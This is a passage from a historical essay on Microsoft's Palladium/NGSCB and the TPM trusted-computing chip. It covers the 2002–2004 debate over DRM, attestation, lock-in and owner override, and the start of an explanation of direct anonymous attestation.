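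Microsoft denied that copy protection was the purpose. Manferdelli said that Palladium and digital rights management (DRM) were "separate technologies" and that neither required the other. He also called Palladium a powerful new way to enforce the rules that DRM sets, since DRM systems had kept their keys in software, where they were easier to steal. The 2003 FAQ, which used Palladium's new name, NGSCB, stated that "NGSCB is not DRM" but also explained how a DRM system could be built on it. According to Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy*, staff from Intel and the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance likewise told the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the technology was not "built or optimized for DRM".

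These denials were accurate but narrow. Neither the nexus nor the chip contained a rule about films, and a PC would still play unprotected files. But the FAQ defined DRM as enforcing a set of rules that the user had accepted, even if the machine's owner later tried to break them. In the film example, Palladium's four functions and a player are enough to do this. Levy reported that Microsoft was already offering Palladium to studios and record labels.

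The two projects were also linked inside Microsoft, whose *Q&A* (2003) mentions a single Windows team that had been working on both the DRM strategy and Palladium. Microsoft held a patent on a "Digital Rights Management Operating System", which many critics thought described Palladium. Young's *Microsoft censors Newsweek* (2002) reported that John DeTreville, a Microsoft programmer named in the patent, denied that it did. LaMacchia's slides list DeTreville among the key contributors to Palladium, so he was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in the answer.

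The design is better evidence that Microsoft meant what it said about other uses. The first version left audio output unprotected, so anyone could have recorded music from a protected player, and Microsoft accepted that owners could attack the hardware. Engineers designing mainly for record labels would be unlikely to have left the audio unprotected, although Schoen's notes mention a separate Microsoft project, Secure Audio Path, that might have protected it. Copy protection was probably the origin of the idea and one of several uses Microsoft hoped to sell.

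Microsoft also promised that owners would be "in complete control of their machines and the programs they run". The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, in *"Palladium" Plan for Trustworthy OS Revealed* (2002), wrote that even the PC's administrator could not alter protected material without permission from whoever had secured it. Both statements could be true, because the owner chose which agents to run but could not change what an agent did with its data. According to Schoen's notes, the program that sealed the data could forbid moving it to a new PC, allow the move with the user's password, or require a third party's consent. Critics objected that an owner whose bank or employer insisted on a particular agent had little real choice.

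### A new name and a first demonstration

In January 2003 Microsoft renamed Palladium the "Next-Generation Secure Computing Base", or NGSCB. According to a news report reposted as Neowin's *What's in a name?*, Juarez said the company had long intended to change the name, and admitted that the attention and "misunderstanding" around it had played a part. Another firm also had a claim to the name. In Princeton CITP's *Microsoft De-Names Palladium*, a blogger wrote that the name's bad associations were the more likely reason, and that many of them were undeserved.

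Microsoft first showed the system in public in May 2003, at its conference for hardware makers in New Orleans. It scheduled 16 hours of sessions on the subject, according to *Palladium on Display at WinHEC* (Bekker, 2003), and Gates said that over time NGSCB would be "a feature of all PCs". eWeek described a demonstration in which Microsoft employees played an attacker and a user of a financial trading program. On an ordinary PC, the attacker searched the memory for strings such as "account_number" and altered the program to look for personal information. When the program ran as an agent, the attacker could not read its memory, and altering the program changed its hash, which alerted the server and kept the program from running.

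That last step is the same check the film server makes. In New Orleans, a thief had altered the program, so the customer benefited from the server's refusal. The server would also have refused if the customer had altered the program.

Much of the system was still missing. Biddle said that the nexus had run for the first time during the past year. Intel confirmed that LaGrande existed but gave no details. According to CRN's *Gates Unveils Next Generation Secure Computing Base*, Mike Nash, who ran Microsoft's security business, said that developers would get a preview in October that would mostly emulate the new hardware in software. That month Microsoft published Cram's *Next-Generation Secure Computing Base* (2003), a guide to writing agents. Microsoft planned to deliver NGSCB with Longhorn, the next version of Windows, but Schoen (2005) reported from the same annual conference that NGSCB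 was late and would not be in Longhorn.

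## The case against "treacherous computing" and the industry's replies, 2002–2004

Ross Anderson's list of questions and answers about trusted computing set the terms of the public argument. It was circulating by June 26, 2002, the month of the Newsweek article, when Gerck (2002) commented on it in *TCPA / Palladium FAQ*, a message to a mailing list for cryptographers. (Gerck thought Palladium looked like "vaporware", a product that a company announces early to discourage competitors.) Later critics cited Anderson's list, and defenders of the technology spent much of their time pointing out its errors. Anderson corrected some of them in a second version, published in August 2003.

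### Who sets the rules for a file

Anderson's main claim was that the design would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to "whoever wrote the software it happens to be running". He had in mind programs that restrict what people can do with their files. A media player could fetch rules from its maker's server, which might let a customer play a song only three times, or lend it to a friend only while the customer's own copy couldn't be played. Software companies could already write such rules, but customers could get around them by altering the player or downloading an altered version. Under trusted computing, the altered player would have a different hash, so the chip would withhold the keys to the songs.

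Companies could use the same method against competitors. Printer makers had been putting authentication chips into ink cartridges since 1996 so that their printers could reject refilled ones, and some phone makers did the same with batteries. Each firm had to develop its own hardware, which most software companies could not afford. Anderson expected trusted computing to remove that obstacle by putting suitable hardware into every PC.

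He used a law firm as an example. In 2003 a firm that wanted to move from Microsoft Office to its free rival OpenOffice had to install the software, train its staff and convert its files. Five years later it might hold protected documents from a thousand clients and need a signed digital certificate from each client before another program could open them. The firm would stay with Office, so Microsoft could charge it more.

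This example rests on the economic theory that a software company is worth about as much as it would cost all its customers to switch to a competitor. Suppose leaving Office costs the law firm $40,000 today, and each of the thousand certificates would take up $50 of somebody's time. Leaving would then cost $90,000, so Microsoft could collect up to $50,000 more from the firm over the years without making it worthwhile to leave. A company that already has most of the market can't find many new customers, so it grows by making it more expensive for existing ones to leave. Anderson thought this explained why Bill Gates found e-mail and documents more interesting than music.

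Lucky Green, a regular on the same mailing lists, expected copyright law to reinforce the lock-in. In Green (2002), *Two additional TCPA/Palladium plays*, he argued that once Word documents carried copy protection, anyone who wrote another program to read them would break the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. US authorities had arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov in 2001 over software that could process a protected Adobe document format, and Adobe had suffered a public backlash. Green thought Microsoft could avoid one because the studios and other users of the protection would call the FBI themselves.

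Green's account of the law was too broad. Schoen pointed out in comments to Intel, *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (2003), that both the United States and the European Union had explicitly protected reverse engineering for writing compatible software. Anderson was more careful, arguing that a legal right to reverse engineer a file format is only a right to try. The makers of Word and WordPerfect had each worked out how to read the other's files while making their own harder to read, but a competitor without the keys would have no chance.

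A defender of the technology, writing anonymously in *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), replied that lock-in is acceptable if buyers know about it in advance. People on holiday accept that they can eat only at local restaurants, and software buyers could likewise consider how hard it would be to leave before they bought. If the terms were so bad, a competitor would do well by offering better ones. This is a fair answer for a company choosing its own word processor, but it works less well for the law firm, because the clients choose the protection and the firm can refuse it only by refusing their documents.

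Anderson's example also needs several things to go wrong together. Clients would have to protect documents routinely, and restrict them by program instead of by reader. The program's maker would also have to make it difficult to switch to another program, although Microsoft's design let a program release its data in exchange for the user's password. Anderson accepted that competition authorities might stop Microsoft from encrypting every Word file so that only its own products could open it, and worried more about subtler arrangements. He cited an analysis by the German professor Christian Koenig, which found that trusted computing appeared to break European competition law on several grounds. But he thought that a European ruling might not come until 2008, when customers would depend on the technology too much for it to help.

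### Documents that disappear

Green also predicted that software companies would be able to cancel documents. He reasoned from Newsweek's report that Palladium would allow documents with a limited lifetime. A document can expire reliably only if the reader's PC knows the correct time. Owners can change the clock on an ordinary PC, so any PC that opened such documents would have to go online now and then to get the time from a server. The software company could use the connection to send out lists of pirated programs, then disable those programs and every copy of any document ever written with them. To cancel a single document, the company would need only a sample copy, the serial number of the program that created it, or the public key of the program's licensee. A court could order the company to do this.

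Anderson expected such orders to spread gradually. Police would first seek them against child abuse images, and then people suing over libel or copyright would ask for the same power. Finally, a dictator's secret police could delete everything the author of a dissident leaflet had ever written with that program, including her tax return and her children's birthday cards.

Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the technology "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002) because he thought the plan would make computers systematically disobey their owners. In one of his workplace examples, an employee gets an e-mail from the boss with a risky order. A month later the order backfires, but the e-mail has expired, so the employee can't prove whose decision it was. In another, the boss orders the staff to shred audit documents, and an employee forwards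 the message to a reporter, whose computer won't open it.

A poster signing as AARG!Anonymous (2002) responded to Green's talk on the subject at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. The specification contained no secure clock, time servers or revocation lists. The poster asked whether Green knew from insiders that the consortium planned to add them, or was trying to pressure it by claiming that they were already there. The cryptographer Adam Back replied that leaving a function out of the first phase did not guarantee that it would stay out.

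A week later, the same poster's *Seth on TCPA at Defcon/Usenix* (AARG!Anonymous, 2002) argued that Microsoft did not need a security chip to cancel documents. If Microsoft built a worldwide revocation list into ordinary software, some people would patch their copies, but 95% or more of ordinary users would be stuck with it. One service already encrypted e-mail with a central key and destroyed the key when the message was due to disappear. The chip would not make cancellation complete either, because anyone who extracted a document from the protected system could share copies outside it. The poster could imagine companies wanting revocation lists for their own documents, but not a single worldwide list.

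One participant in the debate joked that a word processor company might as well scramble all its customers' documents and demand a million dollars for the keys. John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, replied that Windows XP and Office XP already worked rather like this, because they let customers enter data for a while and then locked up until the customer registered with Microsoft (Gilmore, 2002).

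The anonymous poster was right that a company could cancel documents without the chip, and that it would have trouble cancelling one that many people wanted to keep. Stallman's e-mail example is a harder case, because the employee has no reason to copy the message until the decision goes wrong. Today the employee could use a mail program that never deletes anything, but with attestation the company's server could refuse to send mail to that program. Schoen also took a position between the two sides. He argued that remote cancellation was not part of Microsoft's design and that somebody would have to write it into a program or add it in a forced upgrade, but that once it was there, the owner would find it practically impossible to override.

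Anderson extended the argument to international politics at a Trusted Computing Group symposium in Berlin in July 2003. He imagined a President Clinton in 2010 with two red buttons on her desk, one to send missiles to China and the other to turn off all the PCs in China, and asked which the Chinese would fear more. Someone in the audience asked about the button for Europe's PCs.

In his list, Anderson used the remark to show what might follow once turning trusted computing off had too many drawbacks. In a separate example there, he supposed that everyone in China used the same pirated copy of Office. If Microsoft blocked that copy on trusted PCs, Chinese users could use ordinary ones. But Microsoft could also make trusted PCs everywhere else reject any file created with the copy, and Chinese users could then no longer exchange documents with the rest of the world.

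The design had no such button, since a TPM can't stop a program. Back had compared trusted computing to the Clipper chip, and Biddle (2002) wrote to him that Palladium had no master key and that Microsoft would not hold the keys to other people's computers. Anyone could also inspect the nexus for a backdoor. A US government that wanted to shut down foreign PCs would have to order a software company to disable its own programs remotely, which was possible without trusted computing. With trusted computing, though, files sealed to the original program would stay locked even if engineers abroad managed to repair it. Anderson conceded that he might have exaggerated, but only slightly. He was mainly worried that a government could not easily replace Windows with Linux in the middle of a crisis.

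### Linux and the GPL

Linux and many other free programs use the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use and change a program but requires people who distribute a changed version to publish its source code. Anderson had heard that IBM and Hewlett-Packard were working on a version of Linux for trusted computing. He expected the sponsor to remove some features, pay a laboratory to evaluate the result, and obtain a certificate for it. The source code would remain free, but a changed version would lack the certificate and would not work with protected services. Sony's Linux for the PlayStation 2 already had a similar limit, because the console would not run altered versions. Anderson feared that volunteers would lose interest in writing free software once they saw companies take it over this way.

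David Safford, an IBM researcher speaking for himself and not for the company, rejected this in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002), a reply to the first version of Anderson's list. He wrote that no certification of software existed under the alliance's specification and that all the chip's functions worked without an outside certificate. He had checked this on his own machine, which ran both Windows and Linux, and he and his colleagues were preparing to release their Linux code under the GPL. According to Schoen, IBM researchers had released such software by October 2003. The alliance said in July 2002 that it had no plans to certify operating systems or applications. In a passage that Gilmore quoted to AARG!Anonymous (2002), it said that owners would run whatever they wanted and that the two parties to a transaction would decide whether to trust each other's machines.

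Safford was right about the certificate, but a verifier that accepted only listed kernels could still shut out people who had compiled their own. The damage to free software therefore depended on how many services would demand quotes and how many kernels they would accept, and neither IBM nor the alliance could decide that.

### Safford's defence of the chip

Safford complained more broadly that the critics had treated the alliance's chip, Palladium and DRM as one thing. Anyone could download the chip's specification, and the chip already worked with Linux. Palladium also needed new processors and chipsets, and Microsoft held many patents on it that it had not promised to license on reasonable terms. Safford declined to defend either Palladium or DRM. He called DRM "stupid" because it could never be effective and took away rights that consumers already had. But he thought it absurd to condemn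 the chip because somebody might use it for DRM. He wrote that governments had made the same argument when they tried to ban encryption because terrorists could use it.

He also gave technical reasons to doubt that the chip was meant for film studios. Studios would need a chip that its owner couldn't tamper with, but this one wasn't built to withstand physical attacks. IBM had also never recorded its chips' endorsement keys, because no customer had asked it to. Without those records, it couldn't confirm that a laptop contained a genuine chip, so attestation to third parties didn't work on its machines.

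Gilmore distrusted the claim that the alliance had purposes other than DRM in mind. An early draft of its specification, which had since disappeared from its website, listed the delivery of films and songs among the applications that might benefit. A white paper that was still online described a service provider checking a customer's machine before releasing content. AARG!Anonymous answered that the founding companies had wanted different things from the chip, and might be playing down DRM because their critics talked about nothing else. Safford's distinction between the chip and Palladium also became harder to maintain. In August 2002 Biddle wrote that the two were incompatible, but within a year Microsoft was planning to use the next TPM in its own system.

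The comparison with encryption applies to only part of what the chip did. Safford's examples of its benefits were private keys that no virus could steal and encrypted files that stayed locked if somebody had tampered with the operating system. By his account, neither needs an outside certificate, which an owner needs only to prove to a third party that the chip is genuine. A manufacturer could therefore have left out attestation to third parties and kept both benefits. Stallman made a related distinction in a postscript to his essay. A person who decrypts a message with the free program GPG gets an ordinary file that they can copy or forward, whereas the programs he feared would only let them read it on the screen.

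Gilmore had advised the designers years earlier to separate two kinds of functions, those that protect the owner and those that protect others against the owner, so that buyers could accept the first and reject the second. AARG!Anonymous doubted that anyone could separate the two. People who can prove that they will behave honestly can make deals that would otherwise be too risky, so the proof benefits them too. A file-sharing network, for example, could use attestation to keep out the record industry's investigators.

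Peter Trei, who wrote from an address at the security company RSA, asked AARG!Anonymous why he couldn't decide which signing keys the chip trusted, if its purpose was to help him trust his own computer. In reply to a similar suggestion from Bill Arbaugh, another critic, Safford said that owners could load and delete every key except the endorsement key, and could disable all access to that one. Replacing it would have been pointless, because only the key the manufacturer had recorded could be used to show that the chip was genuine.

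Schoen opposed the design but thought that many of its critics had misunderstood it. Their most common mistake was believing that the new PCs would not run existing or unapproved software. The design protected programs by isolating them from one another, so it did not need to ban any. Neither Microsoft's system nor the alliance's chip contained a function for spying on users. The design also did not depend on Windows. At least for the two designs that Schoen examined, this contradicts Stallman's warning that some versions would make it impossible to install a free operating system.

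Anderson accepted some of these corrections in his second version. In 2002 he had written that the chip took control when the PC started, and that owners could never make it ignore pirated software. In 2003 he described it as a passive component that owners could turn off. He still expected there to be lists of approved hardware and revoked serial numbers, but he now thought the nexus would check them.

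### What a server could demand

Schoen's 2003 report focused on what attestation would let a server do. Some banks told customers that they had to use Microsoft's browser, but people with other browsers set them to identify themselves as Internet Explorer. When the Microsoft Network briefly refused to serve pages to competing browsers, users of those browsers got in the same way. If the server could demand a quote, this trick would no longer work. Schoen doubted that sites would make such demands only for security. A site might insist on a particular program because it forced people to look at advertisements.

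He also gave the example of Samba, a free file server program that lets other systems share files with Windows machines. Its developers wrote it after studying the messages that Windows computers exchange, and a Windows PC can't distinguish a Samba server from one of Microsoft's. If each machine could identify the software on the other, Microsoft could lock Samba out permanently. Instant messaging companies had already tried to block programs that competitors or volunteers wrote for their networks, usually with only temporary success, and attestation would make it much easier for them to succeed.

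In his comments to Intel, Schoen also described a hypothetical program that he called "super-spyware". Researchers find ordinary spyware by taking it apart and reading what it sends. A program with attestation could set up an encrypted channel to its maker, using a key that nothing else on the computer could obtain. It could keep its records in sealed storage and send them a few kilobits at a time while it appeared to check for updates. The owner would know the program was sending something but not what, and the program could stop working if the owner blocked the connection.

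*EFF Report on Trusted Computing* objected that Schoen had blamed the wrong function, since sealed storage is what stops other programs from reading a file. It argued that if lock-in was the problem, sealed storage had to go as well. Schoen had acknowledged that sealed storage could make lock-in worse. The objection is correct for documents that a program creates and seals on the owner's own machine, because no outsider has to check the software. It doesn't hold for Samba, which has to communicate with a Windows machine over a network, because sealed storage doesn't help one machine identify the software on another.

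The same author expected attestation to be among the last functions to arrive, if it ever became popular, because it needed a worldwide system of certificates and revocations that everyone accepted.

### "You can always turn it off"

The makers of the technology replied to all these examples that nobody had to use it. Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, told the Associated Press in November 2002 that users could always choose not to run the security features (reposted in Johnson 2002, *MSNBC / AP on "Trusted Computing"*). Biddle had written that outsiders learned a program's identity only if the user agreed. Intel's draft policy for LaGrande required that owners have the choice to opt in. Safford explained that the owner of an IBM machine could turn off the chip by disabling it in the firmware settings, leaving out the Linux driver, or unplugging the small board that carried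 it, which also cleared its keys.

Anderson agreed that owners could turn trusted computing off, unless their employer's administrator prevented it. But if they did, the chip would withhold the keys to their files and bank accounts. He compared the result to changing from Windows to Linux, where "you may have more freedom, but end up having less choice". Many people used Word only because their friends and colleagues sent them Word documents. By 2008, he thought, they might find it intolerable to turn trusted computing off. Schoen told the Associated Press that nobody could force anyone to do anything in particular, but that companies could refuse to deal with people who didn't meet their conditions.

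Schoen developed this argument in his comments to Intel, drawing on a point the economist Thomas Schelling made in 1960 about the secret ballot. A secret ballot protects voters because they can't prove how they voted. Someone who threatens a voter can't find out whether the threat worked, so there is little point in making it. Computer owners had the same protection when nobody could prove what software they ran, because no website could punish them for failing to do so. Once some owners can supply proof, a website can treat those who decline as if they had something to hide. On this view, owners were better protected when they couldn't supply proof than they are when they can choose not to.

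For the same reason, Schoen thought that asking owners to opt in would not solve the problem. People with an unusual browser could lose a service they already used, because other people had opted in.

Suppose that a bank earns $100 a year from each of 100 customers, and would save $5 a year in fraud and support costs on every customer whose machine can attest that it runs an approved browser. Customers who can't attest will leave if the bank demands it. If 50 customers can attest, the demand saves $250 and costs $5,000, so the bank doesn't make it. If 97 can, it saves $485 and costs $300. The bank gains from the demand once 96 customers can attest, or 91 if half of the others would switch browsers instead of leaving. The remaining customers then face the demand because enough others can comply, though they never made a choice themselves. The alliance hoped to reach nearly everybody, and in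 a January 2000 white paper, which Schoen quoted, it aimed to make trust as much a part of every PC as memory and graphics.

*EFF Report on Trusted Computing* argued that the critics were making the wrong comparison, because they assumed that every service would exist without trusted computing and that the technology would only add conditions. In its view, some services would be too risky to offer without the technology, and customers who refused those would be no worse off than before. A technology that makes new voluntary arrangements possible and rules out no old ones "cannot be entirely evil". This argument works well for a studio that would otherwise not rent its films online at all. It doesn't work for the bank's customers, who already have their accounts and would face a new condition for keeping them. The disagreement depends partly on whether companies would use attestation mostly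 for new services or for existing ones, and nobody had evidence on that in 2003.

The two sides also meant different things by control. Intel's policy treated it as the power to switch functions on and off. Schoen replied that nobody would say a buyer controls a computer merely because she can turn it on, since control normally includes installing and removing software, running debuggers, and making backups. He wanted owners to decide both whether to give an attestation and what it contained. *EFF on the Intel LaGrande Technology Policy* (Bechtold, 2004) likewise pointed out that an off switch is useless to people who have come to depend on the technology because everyone around them uses it. They need to be able to turn off its parts separately.

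Charney replied that customers could judge Microsoft by its actions. If the company broke its word, its brand would suffer and it would lose market share. That would discourage abuse as long as customers could leave, but Anderson argued that they would find leaving too expensive. Intel admitted that it couldn't control what other companies built on its hardware. Schoen noted that it had managed this elsewhere. Intel's license for DTCP, a copy protection system, set binding rules on how licensees could use it and was more than a dozen times as long as the LaGrande policy.

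Stallman argued that if people decided individually whether to accept the technology, many would accept it to read the latest Word documents, so he urged them to organise and refuse it together. The Electronic Frontier Foundation preferred to change the design. In comments on the consortium's draft principles in October 2004, EFF (2004) said that only some of the public criticism was justified. It expected some companies to use trusted computing in ways that the draft called "coercion".

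### The objections, sorted

| About | Objection | Made by | Reply, and what the objection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification | The chip takes charge of the PC and looks for pirated software | Anderson, 2002 | Wrong. The chip only responds to commands, and Anderson dropped the claim in 2003 |
| The specification | Machines check lists of approved hardware and revoked software | Anderson, Green | Not in the alliance's specification. A software company could add such lists, with or without the chip |
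| The specification | Free software needs a paid certificate | Anderson, Green | No such certificate existed. A service's list of accepted software could have a similar effect |
| The specification | Some versions would block free operating systems | Stallman | Neither the alliance's chip nor Microsoft's design required this, according to Schoen |
| The specification | Owners can refuse an attestation but can't change what it reports | Schoen | Correct, and intended. Defenders said that attestation would otherwise be useless |
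| Likely use | Protected documents make it too expensive to change software | Anderson, Green | Depends on whether clients protect files routinely and whether software makers block transfers |
| Likely use | Companies and courts cancel documents remotely | Green, Anderson, Stallman | Possible without the chip, which would make it harder for owners to resist |
| Likely use | A government turns off another country's PCs | Anderson | Depends on reliance on foreign software and on a government that can give its makers orders |
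| Likely use | Websites, file servers and messaging services reject competing software | Schoen | Depends on how many machines can attest and whether services demand it |
| Likely use | Spyware hides what it sends | Schoen | Depends on somebody writing such a program and on owners having reasons to keep it |
| Likely use | Turning the functions off becomes too costly | Anderson, Schoen, Stallman | Depends on whether companies attach the condition to existing services or only to new ones |

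## Proposed repairs: owner override, anonymous attestation and design principles, 2002–2005

Schoen objected to attestation mainly because owners could refuse to provide a quote but could not change what it reported. In his Linux Journal column *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, he proposed a command that would make the TPM sign register values of the owner's choice instead of the real ones. Only the owner could use the command, and only while physically at the machine. A bank customer with an unusual browser could then have the computer attest to the browser the bank expected.

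### What override keeps and what it gives up

An ordinary quote shows a verifier whether the software on a machine has changed. With override, Schoen explained, it would show whether the software had changed without the owner's knowledge. Override would require someone to be physically present at the computer and prove ownership, which malware can't do, so a quote from an infected machine would still contain measurements that differ from the expected ones.

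An earlier version of the idea gave the owner a manual override for reaching all the data on the machine, including data protected by DRM. The blog Freedom to Tinker welcomed it but pointed out that people other than the owner often have physical access to a computer. The 2003 proposal therefore also required the owner's credentials. This kept attestation useful for employers, since a company owns its employees' computers and can keep the credentials to itself.

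Schoen listed what would survive and what would not. The table applies his list to some typical uses:

| Purpose of the check | Ordinary attestation | With owner override |
|---|---|---|
| A company looks for malware on its own laptops | Works | Works |
| A company controls which programs employees run on its laptops | Works | Works, because employees lack the owner's credentials |
| A game server keeps out players with altered software | Works | Fails |
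| A research project that borrows volunteers' computers rejects faked results | Works | Fails |
| A film studio sends films only to an approved player | Works | Fails |

A hypothetical example illustrates how much the last three lose. Suppose that 1,000 people use a service that forbids modified software, and 10% of them break the rule. Without override, a violator passes attestation 1% of the time, perhaps through a hardware attack, and everybody else always passes. One of the 100 violators then passes along with the 900 other users, so the chance that a machine that passed belongs to a violator is 1 in 901, or about 0.1%. With override, all 100 violators pass and the chance is 10%, the same as before the check, so attestation gives the service no information about who breaks the rule.

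Now suppose that the 1,000 machines are a company's laptops and that 10% of them carry malware that changes the measured software. The malware can't use the override, so a passed check still lowers the chance of infection to about 0.1%. Override therefore does damage only if the verifier distrusts the owner as well as intruders. A bank might distrust both its customers and intruders. If a customer used override to hide an unusual browser, the quote would also hide any malware on the machine, because the signed values would no longer depend on what was running.

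### Objections and the companies' refusal

*EFF Report on Trusted Computing* compared override to fixing the limitations of cryptographic certificates by letting anyone forge them. It said that asking for the removal of attestation would be simpler. The company laptops are a reason to keep attestation, since they benefit from it and lose nothing through override. But the paper was right that the override proposal was vague. Schoen later acknowledged that nobody had yet done the necessary research on the user interface. That research mattered because malware that couldn't use the override itself might still display a message that tricked the owner into using it.

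A commenter on CITP Blog's *Fixing Trusted Computing* thought the consortium's help was unnecessary, because hobbyists would soon sell hardware modifications that could attest to anything, just as they had sold modifications for game consoles. Another commenter replied that hardware attacks cost far more than software ones, that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act might forbid them, and that manufacturers could make them harder. The same commenter added that people shouldn't have to attack their own computers to make them work as they wish.

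Stefan Bechtold, a legal scholar, thought that override would do too little and too much. In *Owner Override*, he noted that a service could still lock out competing programs by accepting only those that held a secret, which the approved program would keep in sealed storage. This lock would be weaker than attestation because the service must first get the secret into the approved program, and a skilled owner could copy it on the way, though most owners could not. Override would also make trusted computing useless for DRM. Bechtold was critical of DRM but did not want to rule it out, and he thought that copyright or criminal law might forbid an override in some circumstances anyway. He added in *Owner Override and Distributed Computing* (Bechtold, 2003) that projects that spread a calculation over many people's computers need a way to identify and exclude malicious participants.

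The companies refused. IBM gave its reasons in an interview with the German news site Golem.de. Weis and Bogk (2004), two critics of the technology, quoted the interview at length in their talk *Trusted Computing 2004*. An IBM consultant said that owners were free to leave the chip switched off, that override would harm users, and that the consortium was not discussing it. His example was a bank that used override to attest that a faulty system was sound, leaving its customers unable to tell whether they were dealing with a secure machine. Weis and Bogk mocked this under the heading "very strange banks", but the consultant was right that a bank could use override on its own servers, just as its customers could on their own machines. With override, Microsoft's example of an online shop that proves it will delete a customer's address would fail for the same reason.

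Members of the Trusted Computing Group raised a similar case with the EFF. A company might send trade secrets to a business partner under a contract that limits their use, and want the partner's computers to enforce the limits. If the partner could override its own machines, its promise would be worth less. Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, thought that this market was mostly speculative, but he took the objection seriously enough to suggest alternatives:

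- The consortium could drop attestation and keep sealed storage. The owner would start the PC from a trusted disk and seal a secret to that state. If the machine could still produce the secret later, the owner would know that its software hadn't changed. A stranger would learn nothing, because only the owner knows what the secret stands for.
- The TPM could give its private attestation keys to the owner, or accept keys that the owner had generated. The owner could then sign any statement, so a verifier would have to trust the owner as well as the chip. This would need fewer changes to the design than override.
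- Outside parties could certify a TPM for named organisations only. Two companies with a contract could check each other's machines, but a website couldn't check its visitors'.
- Verifying a quote could take a lot of computing.

Schoen called the last idea "slow attestation". The TPM would add a random number to the register values before signing them, without revealing the number, so the verifier would have to search for it. Somebody with many computers could divide up such a search, so he preferred a puzzle that must be solved one step at a time. If each check took ten minutes of computing, a company that checked 500 laptops once a week would need about 83 hours of computing per week, which one machine could supply. A website that checked ten million visitors a day would need about 69,000 machines running around the clock. The scheme would fail if websites found some other property of the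 computer that reliably revealed its software.

Bechtold compared override with a legal rule under which quotes would always be accurate, but a service could reject a machine only for security reasons. AOL, for example, could not use attestation to keep Yahoo's program off its instant messaging network if that program were equally secure. Similarly, the settlement that ended the US antitrust case against Microsoft in 2002 let the company withhold technical details of its security functions to protect security but not to prevent competition. Bechtold saw two drawbacks to the rule. Some countries, especially the United States, were unlikely to adopt it soon, and companies could easily present an anticompetitive decision as a security measure, as the court in the Microsoft case had noted. He didn't decide between the two approaches, and suspected that lawyers would tend to prefer the rule and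 technologists the override. The rule has an advantage over override for services with good reason to distrust owners, since a game server, for example, could still exclude cheats.

### Voluntary principles

Intel and the Trusted Computing Group wrote their own rules, but neither set was binding. Intel's draft policy said that owners should keep control over LaGrande's functions "to the degree feasible". Schoen pointed out that this left the main question open, because a company that ran its own closed network might find it feasible to let owners decide what a quote contained, while an online film service would not. He also argued that a quote can harm people even if it doesn't identify them, because a seller who knows what computer and software a customer uses can better judge what the customer can be made to pay for, such as an upgrade.

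In a June 2004 briefing, the Trusted Computing Group (2004) said it was committed to preserving consumers' choice of hardware, software and platforms. Its draft design principles, which Schoen reviewed that October, were franker than most of the industry's statements. They acknowledged that the technology might "significantly alter the balance of power" between the owners of data and the owners of computers. They opposed coercing people to use the TPM's functions, but accepted it where an industry thought it necessary for staying in business. The draft's example was a bank that "might not stay solvent for long" without remote attestation. Schoen replied that banks were managing without it, and that even the recent rise in phishing had not caused any widely publicised bank failures. Since most companies describe their controversial decisions as necessary, he thought the exception would cover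 most of the coercion that the principles opposed. Competitors might also copy the first company to demand attestation, for fear of losing business.

The draft was close to Bechtold's legal rule on competing software. It allowed a program to refuse to work with another only for "clearly-articulated security goals". Schoen asked who was entitled to be told these goals, and what could not count as one. A company could also describe blocking unauthorised software for disabled people as a security goal. He wanted the consortium to say that the owner's security policy would prevail in any conflict.

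He also argued that attestation would harm minority software even if everyone followed the principles in good faith. The developers of Samba, the free file server, had made it work with Windows at their own expense, and nobody on the Windows side had to do anything. If a server accepted only approved software, somebody would have to examine each new program first, and proving that one was secure enough might cost millions of dollars. The server's operator would have little reason to pay this for a program that few people used, so few services would support it and even fewer people would use it.

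Netrek, an old multiplayer game, already had this problem. Its developers published the source code and wanted others to write compatible software, but they also wanted to stop cheating. The servers therefore accepted only copies that the developers had approved, so players who built their own version from the source code could not join.

Neither document had an enforcement mechanism. Schoen expected that many developers would never hear of the principles and that others would ignore them. A developer might even break them unknowingly, because an operating system such as Microsoft's would pass the chip's functions on to other programs, whose developers might not know where the functions came from.

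### Why owners distrusted the privacy certification authority

The consortium made more progress on the privacy problem that each TPM's unique endorsement key creates. *Symposium „Trusted Computing Group (TCG)“* (Boedicker, 2003), written after the Berlin meeting of July 2003, notes that the key identifies a device, not its user. But a shop that has delivered a parcel to the user can link the device to that person.

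Putting the same key in every TPM would have avoided this, but it would not work in practice. As Camenisch (2007) describes in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, once somebody extracted and published the key from one chip, verifiers could no longer tell a genuine TPM from a fake.

The consortium's first solution was the outside authority that certifies attestation keys, which it called a "privacy certification authority". If somebody published a stolen endorsement key, the authority could remove it from its list. It could also refuse an endorsement key that suddenly appeared in too many requests, which might mean that copies were in use.

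The weakness was that the authority knew which attestation keys belonged to which machine. If it cooperated with a verifier, or if its records leaked, the verifier could identify the machine. It also had to take part in every transaction, so it had to be always online but as secure as an ordinary certificate authority, which normally works offline. Schoen added that the verifier decided which authorities to accept, and could choose to accept only those that protected privacy badly. *EFF Report on Trusted Computing*, which defended most of the technology, said that these authorities were "obviously never going to work" and that the companies would probably give up and let the system compromise privacy.

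### Direct anonymous attestation

Version 1.2 of the TPM specification, which came out in November 2003, contained a better solution. *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) describes the scheme, which lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is. An issuer, such as a computer maker, gives each TPM a credential once, and the TPM can then use it with any verifier without involving the issuer again.

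The issuer first publishes four numbers: n, R, S and Z. The number n is the product of two large primes, which the issuer keeps secret. The TPM chooses a secret number f and sends the issuer a value that is based on f but doesn't reveal it. It uses its endorsement key to show that this value came from a genuine chip. The issuer replies with a credential that consists mainly of two numbers, A and e, which satisfy

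Z = A^e × R^f × S^v (mod n)

where v is a random number that helps to hide f, and "mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. In words, the TPM's secret and the random number each produce a factor, and the issuer supplies the missing factor that brings the product to the public number Z. Anyone can work out how large the missing factor, A^e, must be for a secret of their own. To get A from it, they would have to take a root modulo n, and nobody knows a practical way to do that without the two primes.

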